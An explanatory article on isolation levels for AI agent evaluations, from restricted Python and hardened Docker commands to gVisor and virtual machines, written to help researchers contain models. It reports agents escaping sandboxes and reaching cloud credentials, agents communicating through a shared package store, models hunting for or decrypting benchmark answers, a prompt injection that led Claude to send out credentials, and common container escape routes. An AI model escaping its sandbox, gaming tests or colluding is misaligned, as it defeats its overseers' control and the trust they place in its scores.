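# Sandboxing levels for AI safety research: restricted Python, Docker, gVisor and full production isolation

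## What a sandbox for an AI model is and what it must stop

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running code that nobody fully trusts. It limits which files the code can read or change, how much memory and processor time it can use, and which other computers it can contact. Software developers use sandboxes routinely, and AI safety researchers need them because the models they test now write and run code. A model that works this way is called an agent. It issues a command, reads the result and issues the next one, often with nobody checking the command before it runs.

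The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released a set of sandboxing tools in August 2025. Its announcement, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, explains that there are mature solutions for running untrusted programs, but agents are harder to sandbox because researchers can't predict which tools the model will need, how well it will use them, or whether it will pursue aims of its own. A very tight sandbox may also be useless as a test. AISI found existing products that ran Python securely but blocked the agent's access to the file system or the internet, which many realistic tasks require.

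### The path of one command

An agent evaluation consists of a model, an evaluation harness and a sandbox, which normally run in different places. The harness is a program that calls the model, passes the model's commands to the sandbox and records the results. AISI's harness is Inspect, an open-source framework that other testing organisations also use. AISI's documentation page *Sandboxing* includes a toy evaluation small enough to follow from end to end.

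The model has to answer whether a file named bar.txt exists in the current directory. Inspect first starts a new Docker container (a group of processes with its own view of files, network and users) and copies into it a file of that name containing the word "hello". It then sends the model the question and a description of one tool, list_files. The model can only produce text, so it writes a request to call list_files on the current directory. Inspect runs the tool's code, a few lines of Python, in its own process, and that code passes the command ls, which lists a directory, to the container. The container runs ls and returns the text "bar.txt". Inspect adds that text to the conversation and calls the model again. The model answers yes, and a scoring function compares this with the right answer.

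A serious evaluation replaces list_files with a general command line and repeats the loop many times, but the layout stays the same. In this example, only ls ran in the sandbox. AISI warns its users that choosing a sandbox does not move the tools, the agent's program or the scoring function into it. A tool written to open files directly would open them on the machine that runs the harness.

*How we contain Claude across products* describes a different arrangement used by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The first version of its desktop product Cowork ran the agent's loop inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Any failure during the virtual machine's startup made the whole product unusable, so Anthropic moved the loop out and left only code execution inside. Anthropic says this change sacrificed little security.

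Wherever the loop runs, the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model) stay outside the sandbox, on the servers that compute the model's replies. These servers are often in another company's data centre. When an agent's code escapes, the running command can reach whatever its new access allows, but the model has not copied itself. Stealing the weights would take a separate break-in to the servers that hold them.

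How separate the sandbox is from the model's weights depends on who runs the test. An outside evaluator who calls a commercial model over the internet doesn't hold the weights. A lab testing its own unreleased model keeps both the sandbox and the weights on its own infrastructure, so an escape could be a first step towards stealing the weights. When OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes in the summer of 2026, they eventually gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud and reached credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

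A sandboxed model can reach the harness more easily than the weights. The harness needs credentials to call the model, and it can often read the researcher's files. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, runs its evaluations on a platform named Hawk. METR's *Isolation Levels*, part of the platform's documentation, explains that Hawk rejects Inspect's option of running commands without a sandbox because those commands could reach the harness's credentials and files. A sandbox doesn't remove the problem entirely, because data flows back from it to the harness. AISI expects that sandboxed agents may in future try to attack Inspect's code from inside the sandbox, and is working on defences.

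### Kernels, system calls, root and egress

A program can add two numbers using only the processor, but it has to go through the kernel to open a file, start another program or send data over a network. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes. Each request to the kernel is a system call. The ls in the example makes several to open the directory, read the names in it and write them out. The kernel checks what the program's user account is allowed to do, then either does the work or returns an error.

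Nearly every other rule on the machine depends on the kernel's checks, so a flaw in the kernel is unusually serious. According to METR, code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. Ordinary containers on the same host (the machine that runs the sandboxes) all share its kernel.

Root is the administrator account on a Linux system and can override most permission checks. A researcher can run the agent's commands under a lesser account, but AISI advises against relying on this to contain an adversarial model, since a capable one may get root inside its container. METR's stricter setting allows for this possibility. The agent may be root there, but root keeps only a few of its usual powers. A good part of sandbox design consists of preventing root in the sandbox from gaining the powers of root on the host.

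Egress is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. An evaluation can block all egress and still work, because the harness calls the model from outside the sandbox. If the settings permit a connection, data can leave without a kernel flaw, because sending a file to a stranger's server uses the same ordinary system calls as fetching a web page.

The word "escape" has a narrow and a wide sense. gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program, and its *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* uses the narrow sense, in which an escape lets arbitrary code run on the host. In the wide sense, an agent escapes when it gains access to anything outside the sandbox that the designers wanted to keep out of reach, whether or not it touches the host. The wide sense suits AI evaluations better, because an agent that finds an open route to the internet and downloads the answers ruins the experiment even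 if it never compromises the kernel.

### What can go wrong

The simplest danger is an accident, such as a model misreading its instructions and deleting the wrong directory, or restarting a service that someone else depends on. In 2025 AISI named accidental damage to infrastructure as its main current concern, ahead of deliberate attacks.

A command can also do harm by never finishing. A loop that keeps writing will fill a disk, and a program that keeps allocating memory will leave too little for everything else on the machine. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* recommends a resource limit on every sandboxed container, because one faulty or malicious program can use up resources that other programs need. AISI's sample configuration gives a container one processor and half a gigabyte of memory, and Inspect by default caps the output of a single command at 10 megabytes. Its built-in sandboxes keep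 only the last part of an oversized output and still report success, so a careless researcher may score an incomplete result without knowing it.

A sandbox must also stop the agent from reading secrets such as passwords and access keys and, during a test, the answer key. Anthropic has seen Claude models search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test and, in another case, work out which benchmark they were taking in order to decrypt its answers. Isolating the sandbox from the host does little to prevent this if the answers are inside the sandbox. The surest way to prevent credentials from leaking out of the sandbox is to keep them out of it entirely.

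Changing the host is worse than reading from it, because the change can outlast the experiment. A common way to make such a change is through a folder that the sandbox shares with the host, which researchers set up as a convenient way to hand over data or collect results. By default, Inspect blocks shared folders that a Docker sandbox can write to because, according to AISI, even one may let an agent alter the settings of later sandboxes and give them more privileges than the researcher intended.

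Large evaluations run many sandboxes side by side, and these must also be isolated from one another. Inspect gives each test item its own sandbox. Separate sandboxes may still share a service that agents can use to communicate. OpenAI later reported that agents there had communicated through a shared store of software packages in May 2026. Besides any danger it poses, such communication means that a score no longer measures what one agent can do alone.

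The last item is internet access, which probably has the widest consequences because it lets the model reach other people's systems. It also makes several of the earlier problems worse, since the model can search for answers online and send stolen secrets out of the sandbox.

SandboxEval is a test suite that checks for some of these failures. It runs untrusted code in an evaluation harness and looks for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access, according to the review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

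### Carelessness, shortcuts and attack

How strong a barrier must be depends on the program it contains. A carelessly written program hits a limit by accident, and though it may repeat the same mistake a thousand times, it does not search for a way around. Nearly any barrier will stop it, provided the barrier covers whatever needs protecting.

A model looking for a shortcut is harder to contain, because it will try whatever seems likely to help it finish its task. O'Rahilly and Kaviani, two researchers at Anthropic, tested this behaviour in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026). They gave models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. The scenarios were designed to be tempting, with a way out already there, so this figure is not an estimate of how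 often agents leave an ordinary sandbox. The results do show that a model with no hostile aim can cross a boundary simply to finish its work.

A deliberate attacker targets the sandbox boundary itself. It will search for flaws, combine them, and perhaps hide the traces. In ordinary computer security such an attacker must first get in, but an agent starts inside with a command line, so the only open question is whether it can get out. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), the paper on AISI's escape benchmark, uses this threat model. The attacker can also be a person who uses a well-meaning model to carry out the attack. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a harmless-looking prompt that included an instruction to send out the colleague's cloud credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repetitions.

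A model looking for a shortcut may use the same methods as an attacker. According to Axios, OpenAI said its agents were trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations when they used such methods in 2026. A sandbox must stop these methods whatever the motive. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) says reviews of recent incidents show that determined agents can escape from processes, containers and virtual machines.

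### Three axes and four levels

Because the dangers differ in kind, a sandbox is better described along several axes than on a single scale from "weak" to "strong". AISI uses three axes to classify isolation. The tooling axis covers which tools the model can call and whether it can execute code. The host axis covers how well the sandbox keeps the model from breaking into the underlying machine. The network axis covers which outside systems the model can contact. A researcher sets each axis separately, ideally by matching the containment to the risk of the work, as AISI advises elsewhere.

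A sandbox can protect well against one threat and leave another unchecked. METR's platform has a setting named "strict", which removes the sandbox's privileges and normally keeps it off the host's shared kernel. Under the same setting, one line of configuration can open access to the whole internet on every port. METR allows this because some evaluations need the web. An agent in such a sandbox would find it hard to reach the host, but it could send anything it had read to anyone on the internet.

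An agent's tools can likewise bypass its network restrictions. Some model providers offer a web search that runs on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules have no effect. METR tells its users to treat enabling this search as granting network access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states that a sandbox gives complete protection only if everything the agent can do passes through it.

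The four levels of isolation in common use differ mainly in what separates the agent's code from the host's kernel.

| Level | Boundary it relies on | What handles the code's system calls |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Python | The interpreter's rules about which operations the code may use | The host's kernel |
| Docker container | The host kernel's separation of one group of processes from another | The host's kernel, which all containers share |
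| gVisor | A user-space kernel, an ordinary program that stands between the container and the host's kernel | gVisor, for most calls |
| Virtual machine with a controlled network ("full production isolation") | A hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart, plus limits on egress | The virtual machine's own kernel |

Only the last row includes network control in its definition. At the other levels the researcher has to add it, and a container with no network access may be safer for some experiments than a virtual machine with open access. The levels can also be nested. For its escape benchmark, AISI runs each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that breaks out of the container still has to escape the virtual machine.

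## Restricting Python inside the process

The lightest kind of sandbox limits what the model's code can do in Python and leaves the operating system unchanged. The code runs on the researcher's own machine, usually under the same user account as the evaluation harness. A researcher can delete dangerous functions before the code runs, allow only listed libraries, check the code's structure, and limit its time and memory. Most tools combine several of these methods.

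### Removing functions before the code runs

In HumanEval, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2021, a model completes short Python functions and a harness runs each completion against tests. The release included a protective function named reliability_guard, which Hugging Face later adapted.

In Hugging Face's version, the harness starts a new process for each completion and moves it into an empty temporary folder. The guard then sets more than thirty functions to None, including the usual ones for deleting and renaming files, changing permissions, starting other programs and killing processes. A completion that calls one of these functions stops with an error. The harness discards anything the completion prints, runs the tests under a timer, and records "passed", "timed out" or "failed".

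The guard's developers wanted to stop generated code from wrecking the test run, but they wrote in a code comment that "This function is NOT a security sandbox". For example, the guard leaves Python's ordinary function for opening files in place and does not restrict network connections. In the instructions for *human-eval*, the original release, OpenAI urges users to run the programs only inside a robust sandbox. OpenAI also disabled the line that executes them so that users would have to find it and read the warning first. OpenAI itself ran the benchmark in a sandbox built on gVisor.

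### Allowed imports and syntax trees

A list of forbidden functions has to be complete, because anything its developers forget stays available, whereas an allowlist blocks everything that isn't on it. Smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents that act by writing Python, includes a local executor that uses an allowlist. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the executor refuses any import not on its list and any operation its developers have not defined. The default list covers modules for mathematics, dates, random numbers and similar tasks.

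To apply these rules, the executor bypasses the ordinary Python interpreter. It first parses the code into a syntax tree, in which each statement is a node with its parts as smaller nodes beneath it, and then carries out the operations in the tree itself, one at a time. Take a harmless program that adds three square roots:

```
import math
total = 0
for n in [4, 9, 16]:
    total = total + math.sqrt(n)
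print(total)
```

The tree's four main nodes are an import, an assignment, a loop and a call to print. At the import, the executor finds math on its list and loads it. At the assignment, it stores 0 under the name total. The loop contains a second assignment, which the executor runs three times. Each time, it looks up sqrt in the math module, calls it and adds the result to total, while keeping count of the operations. At the last node, it captures the printed result, 9.0, for the agent to read.

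If the first line had imported `os`, the module that handles files and processes, the executor would have stopped there with an error listing the modules the program may import. It would also have stopped an endless `while` loop after a million iterations.

RestrictedPython is a tool for websites that let their users add small scripts. It also checks the syntax tree, but then rewrites the code and runs it in the ordinary interpreter. In the program above, it would replace math.sqrt with a call to a guard function that receives the module and the name "sqrt". The guard either returns the square-root function or raises an error. RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* explains that the default guard rejects any name that starts with an underscore, which by convention marks Python's internals. Developers who use the tool must supply the guards and the list of permitted functions, and much of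 the protection depends on what they choose. The project describes RestrictedPython as "not a sandbox system or a secured environment".

### Limits on time and memory

Checking the syntax tree does little to stop a permitted operation from using too much memory. Python's resource module lets a process set kernel limits on its memory, its processor time and the size of the files it writes. *Running Untrusted Python Code*, a programmer's blog post, sets each limit with a single line. The kernel enforces these limits whatever the Python code does, so they are more reliable than the other restrictions. They are also easy to leave out. For example, Hugging Face's harness calls the HumanEval guard without setting its optional memory limit.

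A timer inside Python takes effect only when the interpreter regains control, so a long calculation in a C library can overrun the time limit. The HumanEval harness therefore also uses a timer in the parent process, which waits one second past the limit and then kills the child process. The local executor in smolagents has a default time limit of 30 seconds, according to Hugging Face's *Python code executors*.

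### The case for staying inside Python

These methods need no container software, administrator rights or second machine, and they are fast. In the sample run that OpenAI published with HumanEval, the harness tested 32,800 completions (200 for each of 164 problems) in just over 16 minutes, or about 34 a second. A researcher can check a new model on a laptop in the time it would take to set up a heavier sandbox.

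Restricting Python inside the process handles the likely problems with short generated programs reasonably well. If a model writes an endless loop or imports a module it doesn't need, the program hits a limit and returns an error message that the model can use to correct itself. *Autonomous AI Agents*, a review of smolagents by the security firm NCC Group, recommends using such code only for logic, arithmetic, text handling and tool calls. If an agent needs a database or the internet, developers should write a specific tool with its own constraints.

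Running the code locally also makes it easier to build an agent. Variables persist from one step to the next, and the code can call the researcher's Python functions directly. With a remote sandbox, the data has to be converted, sent and converted back. Hugging Face's simpler remote set-up couldn't run agents that call other agents, because those calls need credentials, which the company had chosen not to send to the sandbox.

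Hugging Face reported that it had used the executor for many purposes without ever observing damage. This is decent evidence about the risk from careless code, but weak evidence about the risk from code written to escape the sandbox, which presumably made up very little of what Hugging Face ran.

### Why it is not a security boundary

In Python, functions, modules and even error messages are objects, and each holds links to related objects, such as its class. Deleting a name removes one route to a function, but the function stays in memory as long as anything else refers to it. The HumanEval harness relies on this to delete its temporary folder after each test. It saves the functions it needs under other names before the guard runs, so they stay in the process, and restores them afterwards.

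Allowing a library also allows everything the library can do. Hugging Face points out that a program could use a permitted image-processing library to fill the disk with thousands of images without breaking any rules. Libraries also import other libraries, which a program may then be able to reach. Python's `random` module, for example, imports `os`, which controls files and processes, and the smolagents executor needs a special check to block access to it. Large scientific packages contain far more of these imports than anyone is likely to review by hand.

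The third weakness is that a single mistake in the checks can give code all of the harness's permissions, including access to its files and the keys it uses to call the model. HumanEval's separate process helps with programs that hang, but it runs under the same account and inherits the same environment variables, where programmers often keep access keys. That process also runs the completion and records the result, so a program that took control of it could mark itself as passing and make the score wrong, even if nothing on the machine is secret.

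The smolagents executor has more careful restrictions than the HumanEval guard, but it has still failed. *CVE-2025-5120* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes a high-severity escape in version 1.14.0 that used permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. Hugging Face fixed it in version 1.17.0. A few weeks after that entry appeared, JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025) reported another escape, which Hugging Face fixed in version 1.21.0.

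JFrog's attack needs only a prompt injection, meaning text that tricks a sound model into writing the malicious code. O'Rahilly and Kaviani also found ordinary Claude models crossing sandbox boundaries to finish routine tasks. Hugging Face therefore seems to have been too optimistic when it argued that such targeted attacks would require a deliberately corrupted model, which is unlikely with a well-known model from a trusted provider. Its wording has since become more cautious. An early version of its guide called the interpreter "designed for security", while the current reference page states that the executor "is not a security sandbox" and directs users with untrusted code to a remote one.

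### Rexec and pysandbox

Python once included its own restricted mode, a module named rexec. It replaced the built-in functions for opening files and importing modules with controlled versions, and permitted only a list of modules thought to be safe. By default, restricted code could read any file but write none, according to the Python documentation's *rexec*, and nothing limited its use of memory or processor time. The documentation's general introduction, *Restricted Execution*, compared the arrangement to a padded cell that untrusted code could not break out of.

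In January 2003 Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, announced that he was disabling the rexec module. Van Rossum (2003), in *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py*, cited reports of serious security problems that began with Python 2.2 and said the developers lacked the resources to fix them. His note on the code change blamed "new-style classes", a redesign of Python's object system. Earlier versions had known holes, but the redesign opened much larger ones without changing rexec itself. A sandbox built from the language's own rules therefore needs a new review whenever the language changes. Python 3 dropped the module.

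Victor Stinner, another Python developer, tried again with pysandbox, first released in June 2010. It kept most of the standard interpreter and hid the dangerous parts. Stinner (2012), in *Add a frozendict builtin type*, acknowledged that the design was mostly a blocklist, so any omission would be a vulnerability. The first vulnerability was found three months after the release, and more followed. In the autumn of 2013, participants in a security challenge targeting pysandbox found two new vulnerabilities in less than a day.

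Stinner fixed both and then abandoned the project. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) explained that Python gives a program too many ways to inspect itself, and that functions seemingly unrelated to files can still give indirect access to them. A secure product should also have as little code to check as possible, but pysandbox depended on the whole core of Python, more than 126,000 lines of C, and one bug anywhere in it could be enough for an escape. In a later debate quoted in *Challenge* (D'Aprano, 2016), Stinner counted about 20,000 lines of code for text strings alone. Even a program restricted to handling text therefore runs a lot of code that nobody wrote with attackers in mind.

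His other reason was that every fix took away something ordinary programs need. Eventually, pysandbox even blocked programs from deleting an entry from a dictionary, one of Python's basic data structures. He judged it unusable for anything much more complex than arithmetic. It still wasn't safe, and more work would probably have made it even less usable.

Stinner concluded that the whole Python process belongs inside an external sandbox. Coghlan (2013), in *The pysandbox project is broken*, replied that he had some trust only in platform-level mechanisms, such as Linux containers. PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, has a sandbox closer to Stinner's advice. It lets untrusted code use the full language in a separate process, but sends every input or output request to a trusted outside program, which decides whether to allow it.

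### PandasAI and Inspect's "local" mode

PandasAI is a library that lets people ask questions about their data in plain English. A language model turns each question into Python code, which the library filters and then runs. NVIDIA's AI red team came across PandasAI while reviewing an internal analytics tool. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* reports that the filters restricted dangerous operations, but the team got around them by calling functions in libraries that the trusted libraries had imported.

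An attack on PandasAI began with an ordinary chat message that led the model to write malicious code. *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (CERT Coordination Center, 2025) reports that this code bypassed the import restrictions and allowlists and ran in the same process as PandasAI. The library's developers responded with stricter settings, including a check by a language model, and an optional container. NVIDIA expects attackers to get past the added checks and regards only an isolated environment as a reliable boundary, but it still recommends filtering as an extra layer.

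In this case an outsider had to trick the model. In an agent evaluation, the model writes code as part of its task and may try to escape the restrictions unprompted, so filtering its code is even harder.

Inspect has a "local" mode that runs the agent's commands in the same file system as the evaluation. It doesn't restrict Python, but it leaves the harness exposed in the same way. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* tells users to use it only when the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox.

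METR's platform Hawk bans local mode without exception, even for runs on a researcher's own computer. Hawk checks the settings of every task and test item, and also disables the mode in the harness itself so that a late change or a resumed evaluation can't re-enable it. Tasks that only exchange text with the model may still run without a sandbox under METR's looser setting.

The ban covers only the commands an agent issues. Scoring functions still run in the harness's process, so a scoring function that executes a model's answer as Python there, instead of sending it to the sandbox, would undo the protection. EvalScope, another evaluation framework, now requires a sandbox with a container image to run HumanEval, the benchmark the 2021 guard came with.

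## The case for a well-configured container

Stinner and Coghlan both concluded that untrusted Python needs a boundary outside Python. The usual choice is a Linux container. The kernel enforces a container's restrictions, so they apply to every program inside it, whether a Python script, a compiler or a shell.

Processes in a container are ordinary host processes to which the kernel applies special rules. Docker, the best-known software for running containers, sets up these rules with four kernel features.

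### How Linux builds a container

Namespaces control what a process can see. A program that lists the running processes from inside a container finds only those in the same container. Infosec Institute's *How Docker primitives secure container environments* lists six namespaces, which cover processes, user accounts, the machine's name, communication between processes, mounted file systems and network interfaces. The user namespace can map root in the container to an unprivileged account on the host, but Docker leaves it off by default. Without it, root in the container has the same user ID as root on the host, and other restrictions have to limit what it can do.

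Control groups limit how much memory and processor time a container can use. The kernel adds up the usage of every process in the group and enforces a limit on the total. This is stricter than the per-process limits that Python's resource module sets, under which a program gets a new memory allowance for each child process it starts. Control groups don't protect data, as Docker points out, but they stop one container from bringing down the whole machine.

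Linux divides root's authority into separate powers called capabilities. A web server, for instance, can get the power to use low-numbered network ports without the rest. Docker starts containers with only a short list of capabilities, so root in a container normally can't mount file systems or load code into the kernel. The most important omission is CAP_SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrative capability that, according to METR, most container escapes need.

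Seccomp, short for secure computing mode, filters system calls before the kernel acts on them. Docker's default filter allows only the calls on a list and returns a permission error for the rest, which are about 44 of more than 300. Some of the blocked calls affect resources that namespaces don't isolate. The system clock has no namespace, for example, so a container that changed the time would change it for the whole machine.

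Docker blocked other system calls because of known flaws. Some belong to io_uring, a fast interface for input and output with vulnerabilities that attackers could use to break out of containers. The filter also blocks access to the kernel's cryptographic functions through sockets, because CVE-2026-31431 let code gain privileges inside a container.

### One hardened command, option by option

Suppose a model has written a program, solution.py, and a researcher wants to run it once on some data. The researcher has put both in a folder on the host named /srv/task. This command runs the program with most of Docker's protections switched on:

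```
docker run --rm --init \
  --network none \
  --read-only \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/task,dst=/task,readonly \
  --tmpfs /tmp:noexec,size=64m \
  --user 10001:10001 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 512m --memory-swap 512m \
  --cpus 1 --pids-limit 128 \
  python:3.12-bookworm \
  timeout -s KILL 60 python /task/solution.py
```

The first line is housekeeping. It tells Docker to delete the container afterwards and to include a small process that handles shutdown requests properly.

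With `--network none`, the container can't connect to anything but itself, so a program inside it can't download a package, attack a neighbouring machine or send a file to an outside server. The program can still print text, which goes back to the harness and usually on to the model. The setting doesn't restrict custom tools and scoring functions, since these run in the harness.

`--read-only` prevents programs from changing the container's system files. Without it, a program could replace the Python interpreter or plant an altered library for a later command to load. Even with the flag set, a program can read and run everything in the image, the packaged file system from which the container starts. It can also write to the scratch area described below and to a small in-memory area that Docker provides for sharing data between processes.

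The `--mount` line makes the researcher's folder available inside the container as /task, where programs can read its files but not change them. If the folder also contains the answer key or a cloud access key, solution.py can print it. Blocking the network stops the program from sending the secret out directly, but the harness will pass the printed output to the model's provider and save it in the logs.

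Read-only sharing can also leave some files writable. A shared folder may contain another mount, such as a second disk, which older software can fail to make read-only. AISI's Inspect therefore requires fairly recent versions of Docker and the Linux kernel for read-only sharing, and checks that the software running the container can protect nested mounts too. Copying in only the files a task needs avoids both problems.

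Most programs need somewhere to put temporary files. `--tmpfs` provides up to 64 megabytes in memory, so a runaway program can't fill the host's disk with these files, and they disappear when the container stops. The `noexec` setting stops the program from saving another program there and launching it directly, although it can still run a saved script with the Python interpreter.

`--user` runs the program under account number 10001 instead of root, so the program can't change files that belong to root or read those that only root may read. Because the user namespace is off, this is also account 10001 on the host, so the number should be one that nobody uses there. Many Linux systems give 1000 to the first user, so it is a poor choice. AISI's advice not to rely on a non-root account against an adversarial model still applies, and the next two options are there in case the program finds a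 way to become root.

`--cap-drop ALL` removes every capability, so root in this container would have no special powers, though it would still own root's files. `no-new-privileges` stops programs such as sudo from running with their owner's rights instead of the caller's, which is the usual way for a process to become root. Neither option protects against a flaw in the kernel.

The memory, processor and process limits use control groups. If the program and its children together exceed 512 megabytes, the kernel kills at least one of them. The second memory figure equals the first so that the container can't use swap space on the disk. The limit of 128 processes stops a program that keeps copying itself. The program can still use its full allowance until its time runs out. By default, Docker also saves everything the program prints in a log file on the host, with no maximum size. A harness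 that keeps containers running for hours should cap that log.

Docker has no option for a time limit, so the last line uses the standard Linux program `timeout`, which kills Python after 60 seconds. The container then stops, along with any child processes. This timer runs under the same account as the untrusted program, so a hostile program could interfere with it, and the harness also needs its own timer.

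Inspect's Docker sandbox has one timer for the command and another for Docker's response. UK AISI explains that Inspect records whether the command ran out of time or Docker failed to respond. If Docker failed to respond, the command may still be running. Code benchmarks usually count a timeout as a wrong answer, so without this distinction an infrastructure fault would lower the model's score.

The seccomp filter needs no option because Docker applies it by default, and Docker advises against changing it.

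An agent needs a container that lasts longer than this one. Inspect's sample configuration keeps the container running with a command that waits forever, and the harness executes each of the agent's commands inside it. Files the agent creates in one step are still there in the next.

### What containers do well

A container image includes the system libraries, tools and files that a task needs, and a researcher can define one in a short text file. Another team can then rebuild the environment on its own machines, which makes results easier to reproduce.

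An image name such as python:3.12-bookworm refers to whatever version the publisher currently offers, so two researchers may run different software under the same name. AISI recommends pinning the image by its digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents. The researcher must then update the digest by hand to receive security fixes.

Containers also run almost any Linux software. Unlike restricted Python, a container can hold a compiler, a database or a deliberately vulnerable web server. Several containers can form a small network with no route to the internet, so an agent can attack one container from another. METR advises task authors to protect scoring code, reference solutions and hidden tests by putting them in a separate container with no network, which the harness can reach but the agent can't.

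A well-configured container takes little effort to set up. Docker is the only real sandbox built into Inspect, and if a researcher supplies no configuration, Inspect starts an official Python image with the network off. AISI presents its Docker tool as an easy way to get started and reserves virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. If a project later needs something stronger, it may be able to reuse its configuration files, which four of the six other sandbox types that Inspect supports also accept.

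METR's "standard" level, the default on Hawk unless the operator chooses otherwise, usually runs ordinary containers too. Its settings are looser than those in the command above:

| Control | The command above | Hawk's "standard" level |
|---|---|---|
| Host's kernel | Shared | Shared |
| User account | Not root | Root |
| Capabilities | None | The default set, without CAP_SYS_ADMIN |
| Gaining new privileges | Blocked | Permitted |
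| System call filter | Default | Default |
| System files | Read-only | Writable |
| Internet | None | None, unless the task opts in |

METR says most tasks aren't built for a non-root account or read-only system files, so it requires neither, even at its "strict" level. An image that expects root won't start without it, and with read-only system files and no scratch space, even installing a Python package fails. At "strict", METR drops all capabilities but then restores six for root, including those for switching accounts and overriding file permissions. The full set of options therefore suits a short script better than an agent that must install software and administer a machine.

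METR makes up for some of this with other measures. Each attempt at a test item gets a fresh container and disk, which the platform destroys afterwards. The sandbox can't reach the cloud service that issues credentials to machines. The hosts run a minimal operating system with SELinux, which adds access rules that the kernel enforces.

Ordinary containers can also use GPUs, which much AI research requires. None of the hardened alternatives on METR's platform can pass a GPU through to a sandbox. A task that needs a GPU under the "strict" setting must therefore run in an ordinary container, which the researcher must explicitly allow.

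The case for containers is strongest for accidents. A model that deletes the wrong directory destroys only a disposable copy, and a runaway program hits a resource limit. The same settings also block attacks that require network access, administrative privileges or changes to the host's files. Docker describes its containers as "quite secure" by default, especially when processes run without root, but warns in the same documentation that the default capabilities and mounts may not isolate a container completely.

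### All containers share one kernel

Docker's filter allows untrusted code to make more than 250 different system calls to the shared kernel, with arguments of its choosing. A flaw in how the kernel handles any of these could let the code take over the host. Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape, and that agents which run generated code therefore need gVisor or a lightweight virtual machine. The paper has no measurements, but the argument follows from how containers work.

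Extra container settings can't fully resolve this objection. Namespaces, control groups, capabilities and seccomp are all part of the kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can disable them together. The settings make a takeover less likely by reducing the kernel operations available to the code, but they don't limit the damage afterwards.

Docker's own product for coding agents supports the objection. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, it runs each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, whereas containers share the host's kernel. The separate kernel may not have been the only reason Docker chose microVMs, because each agent also gets its own copy of Docker, which is hard to provide safely inside an ordinary container.

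How much this matters for an experiment depends partly on whether the attacker has a flaw it can exploit. Installing updates promptly fixes known flaws. Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs, but AISI says the check doesn't cover security updates. Users are responsible for installing those for Docker, the software beneath it and the host's operating system. Updates don't protect against a zero-day, which is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it.

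Whether a container is enough also depends on what an attacker would find on the host. Docker recommends that a server running containers run almost nothing else. If an attacker escapes onto a dedicated machine with no credentials, the researcher may only have to reinstall the system and discard a spoiled result, provided the machine can't reach anything more valuable. An escape onto a laptop with someone's email, source code and cloud keys is much worse.

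### One careless setting can undo the rest

A container's isolation can also fail without any flaw in the software. Suppose a researcher uses Inspect's automatic configuration, which blocks the network, and writes a configuration file just to give the agent more memory. The new file replaces the automatic one entirely. Unless it also turns off the network, Docker's default applies and, as AISI warns, the agent has outbound internet access. This causes no error, so the researcher may not notice.

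The common misconfigurations fall into a few kinds:

- A privileged container keeps all of root's capabilities and can use the host's devices.
- An exposed Docker socket lets code in the container give orders to the Docker daemon, the background service that creates containers. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't help, because the code can still send requests through it.
- A writable host folder, or a host device made available in the container, lets code change things outside directly.
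- A shared host namespace removes one of the container's partitions, for example by giving it the host's own network.
- Added capabilities or a disabled seccomp filter restore powers that Docker had removed.

The Docker socket is particularly dangerous because it gives control of the daemon, which normally runs as root and can share any part of the host's disk with a new container. Docker therefore says that only trusted users should control the daemon. The evaluation harness has to control it to start sandboxes, so an agent that took over the harness could probably take over the host as well. Docker's optional rootless mode, which runs the daemon without root privileges, reduces this risk.

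Researchers usually have a practical reason for choosing these settings. A privileged container is a quick fix for permission errors, and a shared socket lets an agent build its own containers. AISI notes that both settings arise easily in developer tools, improvised harnesses and fast-moving prototypes. The models it tested frequently escaped through them.

Automatic checks catch many such mistakes. At every level, METR's platform rejects privileged containers, host folders, shared host namespaces and disabled seccomp filters. It also rejects any setting that METR hasn't reviewed, including settings for new Docker or Kubernetes features. (Kubernetes is the system METR uses to run containers across many machines.) The platform repeats the checks just before a container starts, in case a task's code has bypassed the first round.

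Inspect's narrower checks block writable host folders, but AISI warns that privileged containers, host devices and Docker sockets can still expose the host. A small team that uses Inspect with its own configuration files therefore has to check for these itself.

A correctly configured container can still expose a secret to the agent. Kubernetes can place a file containing an access token for the cluster inside a container, and any program that can read the file can use the token. Narasimha lists reading such a token, along with kernel exploits, as a danger of running generated code in ordinary containers, and recommends disabling the token in sandboxes.

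### Kernel filters without a container

Some tools use the kernel's restrictions without building a container. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes one designed for agents that run many short commands on a developer's own computer. Sandlock needs no root access, daemon or image. A sandboxed program runs on the host's normal file system but can open only the paths the developer has granted.

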